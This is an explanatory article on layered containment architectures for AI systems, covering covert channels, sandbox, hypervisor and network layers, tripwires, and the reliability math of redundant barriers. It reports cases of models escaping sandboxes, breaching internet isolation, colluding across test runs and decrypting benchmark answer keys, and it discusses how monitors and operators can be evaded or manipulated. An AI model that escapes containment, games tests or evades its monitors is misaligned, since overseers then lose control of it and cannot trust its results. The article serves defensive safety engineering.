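# Layered containment architectures for AI systems

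## What is a containment architecture, and what must it prevent?

A containment architecture is an arrangement of barriers around an AI system whose behavior its developers cannot yet vouch for. The whole set of barriers is the *container*, and each barrier is a *layer*, which the contained system can attack only after breaking the layers inside it. Security engineers call the use of several overlapping layers of different kinds *defense in depth*, because no single flaw is then enough for an escape. Some layers are software, such as a program that blocks access to most files. Others are physical, such as a computer with no network connection, or are rules about what the system may output and who may read it. Developers use containers to test new models whose behavior they don't yet know. They also use them in finished products, where an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools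 instead of only writing replies) must work on a user's files without having access to everything else.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists worried about untrusted programs long before AI systems were among them. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else, which he called a service. If the service does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence, but if it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign of the leak. Lampson used the term *confinement problem* for the task of preventing such leaks by running an arbitrary program so that it can send information only to its caller.

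In Lampson's most obvious examples, the service writes the data into a file in its owner's directory or sends a message to another program that the owner runs. Other examples are less obvious. The owner receives a copy of the bill, and the service can encode a few bits, perhaps tens of bits, in the amount. If the computer stops two programs from opening the same file at once, one program can signal to another by holding a file open. A service that alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use changes the speed of the whole machine, which any other program on it can measure. That signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

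He sorted these routes into storage that an outsider can later read, legitimate outputs such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of a system that controls its own cooling fan and could use it to send Morse code. According to the *covert channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such a channel connects two cooperating parties, neither of which exceeds its access rights. Access checks may therefore have nothing to report.

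Lampson considered it impractical to isolate a confined program completely by forbidding it to call any other program, because it cannot avoid the supervisor, the part of the system that allocates memory and processor time. The supervisor must therefore be trusted. Under Lampson's rules, any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. The customer, not the service, must determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, which Lampson called masking. The supervisor must enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating unneeded disk traffic. A customer who finds this too inefficient can settle for a limit on how many bits get out.

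All of this assumes that the builder has listed every channel. Lampson conceded that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way" to do so in a system of even moderate complexity, and much of the difficulty in containing AI comes from this limitation.

### A program that can reason about its confinement

Lampson's service is a fixed program whose owner chose the method of leaking in advance, so the leak fails if he guessed wrong about the customer's machine. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to AI. An AI system doesn't have the same limit, because it can examine the machine it runs on, guess what confines it, try something, and revise the guess. It also doesn't need an owner outside. It could use a covert channel to communicate with a second copy of the same model, and it could persuade its own operator to help.

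A system that understands it is being tested has reasons to pass, whatever its real properties, and to gain control of the test environment. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) therefore concluded in *The AGI Containment Problem* that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people at most mental tasks.) A system need not be hostile to behave in these ways. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude models that escaped a sandbox because doing so helped complete the task a user had set.

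### From the program up to the operator

Barriers sit at different heights in a computer, and what the contained system gains from breaking one depends on the height.

The lowest layer is the running program. For a language model, this includes both the software that computes its next words and the environment where the commands it writes take effect, which are often on different machines. A breach of the software would let the system execute instructions of its own choosing instead of the computation its developers wrote. In 2016, it still seemed that a system would need such a breach to run its own code. Coding agents are now given that ability so they can do their tasks, and *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) counts shell commands generated by language models among the untrusted code on developers' machines.

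The program usually runs inside a *sandbox*, software that limits what a program can read, change or contact. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives typical limits for an agent: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no passwords or keys unless explicitly granted. Outside the sandbox, the system has the same access as the user account that launched it, which on a personal laptop can include years of documents and every saved login.

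The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls memory, devices and every other program. A program can open a file or send data only by calling the kernel. A layer's *attack surface* is all the functions that the contained system can call or influence, and the kernel's consists mainly of these calls. NIST's *attack surface* similarly defines the term as every point on a boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Whoever controls the kernel controls the machine, including any monitoring software and log files on it.

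That machine may itself be a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A *hypervisor* is the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from each other and from the host, the physical computer underneath. NIST lists its duties as mediating access to the hardware, isolating the virtual machines from one another while they run, and keeping the traffic between them secure. A system that has taken over its virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. Anthropic's desktop product Cowork originally had six isolation mechanisms, two of which sat outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive such a takeover. If the system compromises the hypervisor too, it can reach everything the hypervisor was mediating. Route Fifty's *NIST drafts guide for hypervisor security* (2014) names memory and storage, which may hold the data of every other virtual machine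 on the computer. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded, after trials with the model GPT 5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to hold a capable agent, with even display support adding to it.

The processor and the devices sit below the hypervisor, along with their firmware, the small built-in programs that make a disk or a network card work. Malicious code in firmware can survive when the owner erases and reinstalls everything above it. AI systems make this level harder to defend because they depend on graphics processors. As Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy noted in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the driver software for these processors has a very complicated attack surface and unavoidably needs low-level access to the hardware.

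The next layer is the network, where containment mostly means controlling *egress*, the traffic that leaves the container. A system that breaks out here can reach other computers, which could give it processing power, places to copy itself, and other people's data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

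The top layer is the human operator, who can choose to open any other layer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that even a confined system that only answers questions leaves people open to traps and social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security). Inattention is the more ordinary weakness. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

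A system does not always have to breach the layers in order. Its output goes straight to the operator even when the kernel and hypervisor are intact, and its computations affect the processor's timing from the first instruction. Drawing a container as nested boxes tends to hide both shortcuts.

Any promise about a container depends on some of these parts working correctly. Together, those parts are called the *trusted computing base*, which by NIST's definition includes hardware and firmware as well as software. Lampson's supervisor was part of the trusted computing base of his design. Calling a part "trusted" means only that the promise no longer holds if that part fails, not that anyone has good reason to trust it.

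### One barrier or a design

Many containers are improvised. A developer wraps the agent in a simple process control or unplugs the network cable, and adds nothing else. Wang and Zheng judge that such ad hoc wrappers give weak guarantees. Unplugging the cable creates an *air gap*, meaning that the computer has no network connection to the outside. This is a serious barrier against one kind of threat, but Babcock and colleagues objected that it does not protect the test records or the hardware of the test machine. A single strong barrier can also draw attention away from a weak spot next to it. According to The Stack, OpenAI engineers were strengthening the sandbox before the July incident while too little attention went to a vulnerable bridge across its perimeter.

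A principled design specifies the threat (what the contained system might try and with what abilities), the policy (what the system may read, change and contact), the mechanisms that enforce the policy, and the assumptions those mechanisms depend on. Lampson's note already separates policy from mechanism, since the customer chooses what may enter the channels and the supervisor enforces that choice.

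*Kairos* (2026), a proposal for policing AI agents, treats the model, its tools, its memory and any process it starts as one unit behind one boundary. Every outside effect must pass through a small, fixed set of channels for files, network and control, where a monitor checks it. The monitor therefore does not need to identify whether a tool or a script caused the effect. The proposal assumes that those channels are the only ones, that the company supplying the model does not collude with an attacker, and that the host and the monitor work correctly. The monitor must also be tamper-proof, always in use, and small enough for people to validate.

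Engineers can check an assumption that is written down, though writing it down does not make it true. Lampson thought nobody could rigorously establish that the listed channels are the only ones. Several incidents of 2026 look like failures to check such assumptions. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* recounts cases in which configuration errors left a route to the internet open while the models' instructions described a closed simulation. Nobody had compared the boundary described in the instructions with the one in the equipment.

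### Three aims that need different layers

The policy depends on what the container is for, and people often run three aims together.

One goal of containment is to keep the system from acting outside its environment. Sandbox, kernel, hypervisor and network controls serve this goal by limiting what the system can reach. Small leaks of information may be tolerable here if they cannot cause any action outside.

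Another purpose of containment is to keep test results trustworthy. A model can spoil a test without touching anything outside its container. Anthropic reports that some models found the answers to a coding test in a project's history, and that others recognized which benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key. Strengthening the barrier around the container does little to prevent this. Developers need logs and monitors that the system cannot alter, answers stored where it cannot get them, and a machine that returns to a clean state between tests. They also need *tripwires*, which are checks that stop the system when they detect a forbidden event.

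The last aim, which was Lampson's, is to keep information from getting out. The information may be a customer's files, an access key, or the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Covert channels matter most for this aim, but how much they matter depends on the size of the secret. A channel that leaks one bit per second would leak a 256-bit key in under five minutes but would take about 250,000 years to leak a terabyte of weights.

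A container can meet one aim and fail another. In a case that Anthropic describes, the virtual machine around its Cowork agent was not breached, but a user's files still left it through a network destination that the policy allowed. The aims can also conflict. Corporate security teams complained that they could not monitor activity inside Cowork, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked their monitoring software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

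### What makes a system strategically superior

A container that is good enough for a careless program may be useless against a *strategically superior system*, an AI system that finds flaws and plans against its container better than its builders can foresee. Four powers matter, and Babcock and colleagues based their 2017 threat model largely on the same ones, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers".

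- **Finding unknown flaws.** This threatens every layer made of software. When the 2017 guidelines appeared, every major sandboxing and virtualization product their authors had examined had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.
- **Discovering side channels.** A side channel is information that a computation gives off by running, through its timing or power use for instance. A system that finds a new one can turn it into a covert channel that the builders never listed.
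- **Persuading people.** This reaches the operator directly, and through the operator every other layer.
- **Planning over long periods.** A patient system can behave well until an opportunity comes, or assemble an escape from steps that look harmless one at a time. Monitors that judge each action separately are poorly placed to notice.

The definition is relative to the builders. A system could be superior to a small university group but not to a large security team, or superior in one power and ordinary in the rest. Models in 2026 show some of the traits such a system would have. TechRadar notes that the models in the July incident were persistent and kept looking for other routes when something blocked them. The evidence on side channels is weaker. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) that agents in separate virtual machines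 exchanged test secrets through the hardware they shared. In most of these tests, however, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a protocol, so the results are better evidence that agents can use a channel than that they can discover one.

Lampson proposed listing every channel and then blocking each one. That alone cannot show that a container will hold a strategically superior system, because by definition the builders' list will have gaps. The argument for the container must also cover attacks that nobody listed.

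## What do the published containment guidelines recommend?

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote two papers on how to build a container for an AI system. *The AGI Containment Problem*, from 2016, lists what a container must guarantee and sketches an example. Their 2017 guidelines, which they republished in 2019 as a chapter of the book *Next-Generation Ethics*, divide the problem into parts and consider how much containment developers will tolerate. Both papers predate the large language models that developers now need to contain, and some of the advice remains much more useful than the rest.

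### A container for the testing period

Both papers present containment as a temporary measure for the period when developers have a working system and don't yet know whether they can trust it, not as a way of living with a dangerous system. Babcock and colleagues call it "not a long-term solution", and to that extent agree with sceptics such as the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement impractical in the long run. In the end, the system's own design should make it safe. It should learn what people value and act on that (value learning), and it should help its creators find and fix its faults, or at least not resist them (corrigibility). A system with both properties would not need a container. Experience with software suggests, however, that developers won't get them right the first time, so they will have to run flawed versions. The 2016 paper warned that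 such a version may interfere with the tests that would expose its flaws.

Babcock and colleagues use a program that learns to play Super Mario to show how an AI system could breach its containment without malice. Its developers reward it for a high score. The game has flaws, and human players of *Super Mario World* have shown that input from an ordinary controller can change the game's software while it runs. A learning program that stumbled on such a flaw might get a better score by altering the game than by playing it. The game usually runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The emulator has flaws too, and it runs on the researchers' computer. The learning program could cross one boundary after another simply because each crossing raised its score, while its developers took the rising score as evidence that it was learning to play.

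The slides on the 2016 paper list scoring well on tests as a likely goal for an AI, alongside taking control of the machine and gaining outside resources. Security flaws help the AI with all of these goals.

### Six requirements for a test that developers can believe

The 2016 paper recommends six properties that must hold whatever the contained program does. The most familiar is that the container has no unintended channels in or out. This extends Lampson's requirement to hardware. The slides cite a 2015 demonstration in which a computer with no network connection sent data to a nearby phone by radio. Input channels matter too, because a program with a precise clock can learn a lot about what else is running on its machine.

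The logs and debugging information must also be accurate. Developers decide whether a system is safe largely by reading records of what it did, so a system that can edit those records can make itself look safe. Log accuracy gets little weight in ordinary sandboxes because their users mostly worry about damage outside the sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) reaches a similar position from concerns about measurement. Its threat model covers corruption of the test equipment as well as harm to the outside world, and the paper proposes that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. By that rule, a test with excellent isolation but editable logs can support only weak claims about deployment.

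Checks on the system must be reliable, meaning a tripwire goes off when the forbidden event occurs and the system cannot disable it first.

Runs must be reproducible so that developers who see something alarming can make it happen again under closer observation. Babcock and colleagues recommend recording all inputs, software versions and random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices), and using programming languages that prevent the order in which parallel tasks finish from changing the result. An agent that consults a live website breaks this requirement because the site may change between runs.

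After a test, developers need a secure reset that returns the machine to a known state and leaves nothing of the AI system behind. This is hard to guarantee. The slides list known cases in which malicious code survived a restart in a graphics processor, and others in which it survived in the firmware of USB devices and the controllers of hard disks.

Finally, tests must be isolated from each other. Otherwise a system could leave information for its successors, or learn things from a series of tests that it would not learn from any single one. This requirement looked rather theoretical in 2016. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that test runs it had intended to keep separate were exchanging information to get better scores. This is close to the Mario example, but with many players.

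Most of these requirements would matter even if the system had nowhere to escape to. The slides add a requirement that the machine run only the code its developers want, in the places they want. That suits a program that plays Mario, but coding agents routinely write and run new code, so only the restriction on where code runs makes sense for them.

### Seven subproblems

The 2017 guidelines turn from what a container must guarantee to the work of building one. Babcock and colleagues wanted above all to avoid blind spots, so they divided the work into seven subproblems instead of trying to solve one of them well:

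1. Threat modeling: what the system might want and what it could do.
2. The tradeoff between security and usability.
3. Concrete mechanisms, meaning existing tools such as sandboxes and virtual machines.
4. Sensitive information: what the system should not learn, and which of its outputs people should not see.
5. Human factors, including manipulation, stress and disloyal staff.
6. Tripwires.
7. Graceful degradation, meaning that a container with one broken part should still hold.

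The guidelines' threat model starts from the theory that an AI system with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The guidelines suggest that even if this theory is false, it still serves as a rough upper bound on how hard the problem is. This is a sensible way to use a disputed theory, but a system that doesn't seek power can also cross a boundary, as the Mario program does.

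The parts of a containment architecture interact in ways that are easy to miss. For example, research on human factors suggests that a tripwire may have to leave some of the AI system's text out of its alarm reports, because quoting manipulative text could manipulate the people who read them.

The guidelines give one reason for optimism about human factors. Only a few people need to deal directly with a contained system, so developers can select and train them carefully, whereas ordinary security training has to reach everyone in a large company. But those few people would also face the cleverest manipulation. A system might also bypass them by getting a message to someone with no training, who may see no danger in an action such as plugging something in.

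### Nested layers and the paths around them

The 2016 sample architecture combines four kinds of mechanism, from the inside out. The AI program is written in a programming language whose rules limit what it can do. For example, a program that never calls a network function cannot open a connection unless it breaks the language's protections. The program runs in an operating-system sandbox, where the process gives up most of its access before it runs anything risky. The sandbox is inside a virtual machine, and the virtual machine is on a network whose routers restrict where messages can come from and go to. The 2017 guidelines add physical isolation and instruction-level emulation, in which software imitates the processor one instruction at a time.

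Babcock and colleagues advise combining mechanisms from different categories because those within one category tend to share strengths and weaknesses. They had found critical flaws in every major product they examined, so they planned for layers that would sometimes fail. They also recommend putting detectors in the outer layers, where the system would have trouble finding them. Detection may end the run after a failed attempt, when the system could otherwise retry the same layer without penalty and keep whatever progress it had made.

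Output such as a log file or an image, however, passes through all four layers as permitted data, and then a program on a developer's own computer opens it. Babcock and colleagues list real flaws in an image library and in the text terminals that programmers use to read logs. Along such a path, the system needs one flaw instead of four, so the container's effective depth is that of its shallowest path. For this reason, the slides call for hardened debuggers, among other tools.

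Developers seem to have taken up this advice late. After the July incident, OpenAI announced changes that included stronger isolation for software that processes a model's outputs and could be compromised by them.

### What competing developers will accept

Earlier work on containment generally assumed a superintelligent system, for which a container is acceptable only if a strong theoretical argument supports it. Babcock and colleagues call this *heavy containment* and doubt that many developers would use it. They therefore define two less burdensome levels, based on what a research group would tolerate.

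| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely users | Groups that don't expect to have a human-level system yet | Groups that know they may have one | Groups that will accept only a provable guarantee |
| Cost | Almost none, in setup or in use | Modest, within the same order of magnitude | Very high |
| Barriers | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Live outside supervision tested with drills, instruction-level virtualization, special hardware | A few yes/no answers as the only output, encrypted computation, a very inaccessible data center |
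| What the system may learn | No sensitive material, with a filter for accidents | A virtual environment with few clues to the outside, and nothing about the researchers from earlier runs | Provably too little to infer anything important about the outside |

The table is based on economic reasoning. If several groups are racing to build the same thing, a group that adopts heavy containment falls behind, and the leading system will then belong to someone less careful. Measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude have a good chance of being adopted by responsible researchers. Inconvenience also matters, so a mechanism that barely slows the computation but doesn't work with the tools researchers prefer belongs at the medium level until someone fixes that. The guidelines also warn about containers that are secure and usable only up to a point, after which a frustrated researcher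 disables something important to get around a limitation.

Light containment is meant for groups that don't have a dangerous system but might build one without realizing it, so that the system does not get out before they notice.

I would put more weight than the guidelines do on a gap in this scheme.

The level of containment a developer accepts depends on its competitors, so it may not match the level its system needs. A developer using light containment must also recognize when it needs stronger containment, which is hard if the system has a reason to hide its abilities.

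Practice has stayed near the light end of the scale. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents the tools the institute uses to test AI agents. Its strongest option, for high-risk tests, is isolation in a virtual machine, which would count as light under the 2017 scheme. That may well be enough for the institute's main concern at the time, which was accidental damage by agents. Its protocol improves on a single scale from light to heavy by grading isolation separately for the tools a model may use, the protection of the host, and access to the network, so a test that needs the internet can still have strong protection for the host.

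Developers have also shown that they will sometimes accept major disruption to their work. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which significantly delayed its research. But it did so after a failure, and the guidelines concern what developers will accept before one.

### Tripwires that read plans and tripwires that watch the machine

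Babcock and colleagues divide tripwires by what they examine. A *semantic* tripwire checks the content of the system's thoughts or plans, and would stop a system that was working out how to deceive its developers. A *technical* tripwire checks only how the program is running. It might detect that the system has modified itself, that its data structures are corrupt, or that code is executing where it shouldn't. The guidelines also suggest using research on honeypots, decoys that attract attackers, to build fake escape routes with alarms.

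In 2017, nobody knew what a semantic tripwire should detect, because that would depend on algorithms that did not exist yet. The guidelines therefore recommended work on technical tripwires and on where to place both technical and semantic ones. A system that can read its own memory should not be able to study its tripwires there and work out how to avoid them. Tripwires can also fail because developers ignore or switch off ones that seem to give false alarms.

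Language models have made semantic tripwires much easier to build, because many models write out their reasoning before they act and a second model can read it. OpenAI had such monitors before July 2026 but was not running them on the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, since it is based on the monitors as they stood after the incident. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests.

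This is still strictly an alarm, because a severe alert calls in people, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI intends to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases, which would meet the 2017 definition.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches only the plans that the model writes down. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) points out that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Technical tripwires don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on what the model reports about itself.

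### Keeping the system ignorant of its container

Babcock and colleagues argued that researchers can make containment safer by withholding information from the AI system, because they control everything it learns from. This is an exception, in their view, to security engineers' usual distrust of "security through obscurity", meaning designs that are safe only while they remain secret. Researchers could leave out manuals for the software the system runs on, books on computer security, psychology or negotiation, and personal details about the staff. Without this information, the system would be less able to devise attacks.

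That premise no longer holds for the leading models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a text corpus of more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The sources include Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), the code-sharing site GitHub, technical documentation and open-source software. Such sources tend to contain manuals for common sandboxes and papers on AI containment. Anthropic may also train on data from its employees' use of internal models. The 2017 guidelines, by contrast, recommend that a developer at the medium level keep the system from accumulating information about its researchers.

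*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best available test of whether developers could remove sensitive material from training data, though it covers a different subject. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents on biology that could help with weapons. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The resulting models lacked the targeted knowledge, did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data, and resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of text. However, they could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

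This last result matters most for containers. An agent with a search tool or a folder of documentation can look up what its training left out. Without either, it may still be able to experiment, and the guidelines acknowledge that such a system could figure out its environment "the hard way, as humanity has".

Computing is also much broader than the subject of the experiment. A developer cannot remove operating systems and networks from the training data and still have a good coding agent. Removing narrower material, such as the design of a particular container, is more realistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a later method that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. This method did less harm to the abilities developers wanted to keep, and it worked better as models grew over a hundredfold range of sizes.

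A filter can only remove material it can identify, so some authors mark documents with a *canary string*. This is a distinctive piece of text used to request that developers leave the document out of training. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Google instead removes the text of specific benchmarks. This misses any benchmark Google didn't think of, as well as other people's discussions of the answers.

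The guidelines' medium-level alternative is to let the system interact only with a virtual environment that contains few clues about the outside. Current models are good at noticing such clues. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to tell which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. The researchers chose their questions to bring out this ability, so the scores measure what models can tell when asked. Models remark less often, unprompted, that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% of transcripts in one test of Claude Opus 4.7. A model that recognizes a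 test has learned something this approach tries to hide, though it may still not know how its container works.

Babcock and colleagues anticipated one of these difficulties. Value learning requires information about what people want, and the same information helps a system manipulate them. They expected this to weaken secrecy as a defense against persuasion and said other measures would have to compensate. The same now applies to secrecy about computers when a model has been trained on the public web. Builders should assume that the system knows the published design of every standard layer, and keep secret only what they can change between runs, such as keys and the positions of tripwires.

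### Graphics processors and clusters

The guidelines left two practical problems open. The first was the graphics processor, which works poorly with virtual machines and whose driver gives a contained system a lot to attack. Babcock and colleagues quote a former Nvidia developer who put the driver at one to two million lines of code, plus about a million for each programming interface it supports. They thought it might help to check and limit a program's calls to the driver, or to modify an open-source driver, but they weren't sure. The second problem was that a large AI system would run on many connected computers. Each would need a trusted enforcer next to an untrusted AI process, and existing sandboxes weren't designed for that.

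Testers of AI agents now mostly avoid both problems. In the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit, the model runs outside the sandbox and only the commands it issues run inside, so the sandbox usually needs no graphics processor or cluster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a similar arrangement, in which a trusted process makes every call to the model and keeps the login credentials away from the agent. Testers can also put the scoring program and the hidden answers out of the agent's reach, which helps meet the 2016 requirement for reliable checks.

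This moves the problem more than it solves it. The model's computation now runs outside all the layers, on the hardware that the guidelines identify as a risk. For a language model, this is less alarming than it sounds, because the computation produces only text until another program acts on it. But the trusted process has to read that text and whatever the sandbox returns, so it lies on one of the paths that skip layers. The institute acknowledges that agents might in future attack its software this way and says it is considering defenses. The original problem also returns in full when the agent's task is to train another model, because the sandbox must then contain graphics processors.

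Babcock and colleagues correctly predicted in the slides that developers would keep their experiments connected to networks so that they could get work done, and would compromise by restricting the routers. OpenAI made this kind of compromise when it cut sandboxes off from the internet but let them reach an internal service for installing software, and containment failed at that service in 2026. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent inherits the connections of the systems it works in, so builders have to analyze the surrounding network as well as the agent. It judges that no containment mechanism for agents is yet mature enough for confident use in the real world. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to secure testing infrastructure, which the first of the two papers called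 for ten years earlier.

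## When are several layers safer than one?

Babcock and colleagues expected each layer of a container to fail sometimes and relied on the others to hold when it did. How well that works depends on how often layers fail together. Designers of aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have studied this question for decades. Much of what they learned applies to containers, although their equipment mostly fails by accident, while an AI may deliberately try to break out of its container.

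### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a contained system has a 10% chance of breaking any one layer. If the layers' failures are *independent*, meaning that learning about some of them doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all the layers fail is the product of their separate chances. Four independent layers would all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 cases.

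*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. But if they always fail in the same circumstances, the risk stays at 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

Testing can hardly establish which case applies. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a tester must see about 46,000 uses in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. Those uses must also resemble the ones the system will meet later, and nobody knows what a strategically superior system would try. A failure probability like 0.0001 for a whole container therefore usually comes from multiplying the probabilities for its layers, which assumes the layers fail independently. Butler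 and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption for life-critical software at very high levels of reliability.

### One cause, several failures

Engineers call it a *common cause failure* when several parts fail for one reason. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides that reason into a root cause, which explains why a part failed, and a *coupling factor*, which explains why the same cause affected the others. In one of its examples, two pressure sensors share a connection to the equipment they measure. If solids plug the connection, neither sensor can detect high pressure, even if both are in perfect order.

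The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put this into numbers. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a shared cause and, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains, that every part in the group fails when that cause occurs. For n layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly:

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the probability that a shared cause defeats every layer, and the second is the probability that all n layers fail separately. With four layers, p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.00007. The total is about 0.01, a hundred times the 0.0001 estimated for independent layers, even though nine in ten of each layer's failures don't come from the shared cause.

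The first term doesn't contain n, so more layers can't reduce it. To get it down to 0.0001, the builders would have to cut β to 0.001, so that only one failure in a thousand had a shared cause. The model is crude, since a real shared cause may defeat two layers out of four and leave the other two working. More detailed models give separate probabilities for two failures, three failures and so on, but they need data that builders of containers don't have.

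### The attacker's skill is a shared cause

All the layers of a container face the same contained system, so its skill affects all of them. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that the value of a second copy of a defense depends on the attack, in reply to the common objection that an attacker who can defeat one copy will easily defeat another. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each of several servers, every server adds about the same amount of work, but if all the servers have the same hidden flaw, the extra ones add almost none.

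Suppose there is a 10% chance that the contained system can break every software layer. Otherwise, it breaks each layer independently with probability 0.1, as before. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones.

| Number of software layers | Independent failures | Shared cause, β = 0.1 | 10% chance that the system can break any software layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
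| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the second layer is worth having, but layers three to ten together lower the risk by less than one percentage point. The risk stays at 10% or more however many software layers are added.

The 10% expresses the builders' uncertainty about whether one particular system has the skill, not how often the system will succeed. Running it again won't change whether it has the skill. The builders can reduce this part of the risk by learning more about the system or by adding a barrier that skill with software doesn't help to break.

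### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make errors independent by keeping programmers apart. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps of its A310, and the Swedish railways did the same for signals. Engineers expected this to improve reliability because they assumed that people who work separately make different mistakes.

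*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered the same faults out of every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

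Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, more than chance could plausibly explain, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

Having the same teachers didn't explain the shared failures either, because programs from the two universities failed on the same cases. About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Even the student who had worked most on such systems made several of the common mistakes.

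The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had spent less than a year programming outside their degree courses. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson defended their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three programs that decided by majority were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of those groups were less reliable than some of the single programs. Separate authorship therefore helped, but much less than multiplying the programs' failure rates would predict, and the benefit varied from group to group.

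One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that compilers and tests may catch the slips that only one person makes but miss the misunderstandings that many people share. If so, the flaws that remain in two well-tested layers may be more alike than the flaws those layers started with, which would weaken containers that rely on several layers.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical account in their 1985 paper *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*. In their model, every input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The choice is from all the programs that people might write for the task. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². For an input chosen at random, the probability is the average of θ² over all inputs:

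P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and the real probability is higher. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, and the other program is more likely to fail on a hard input.

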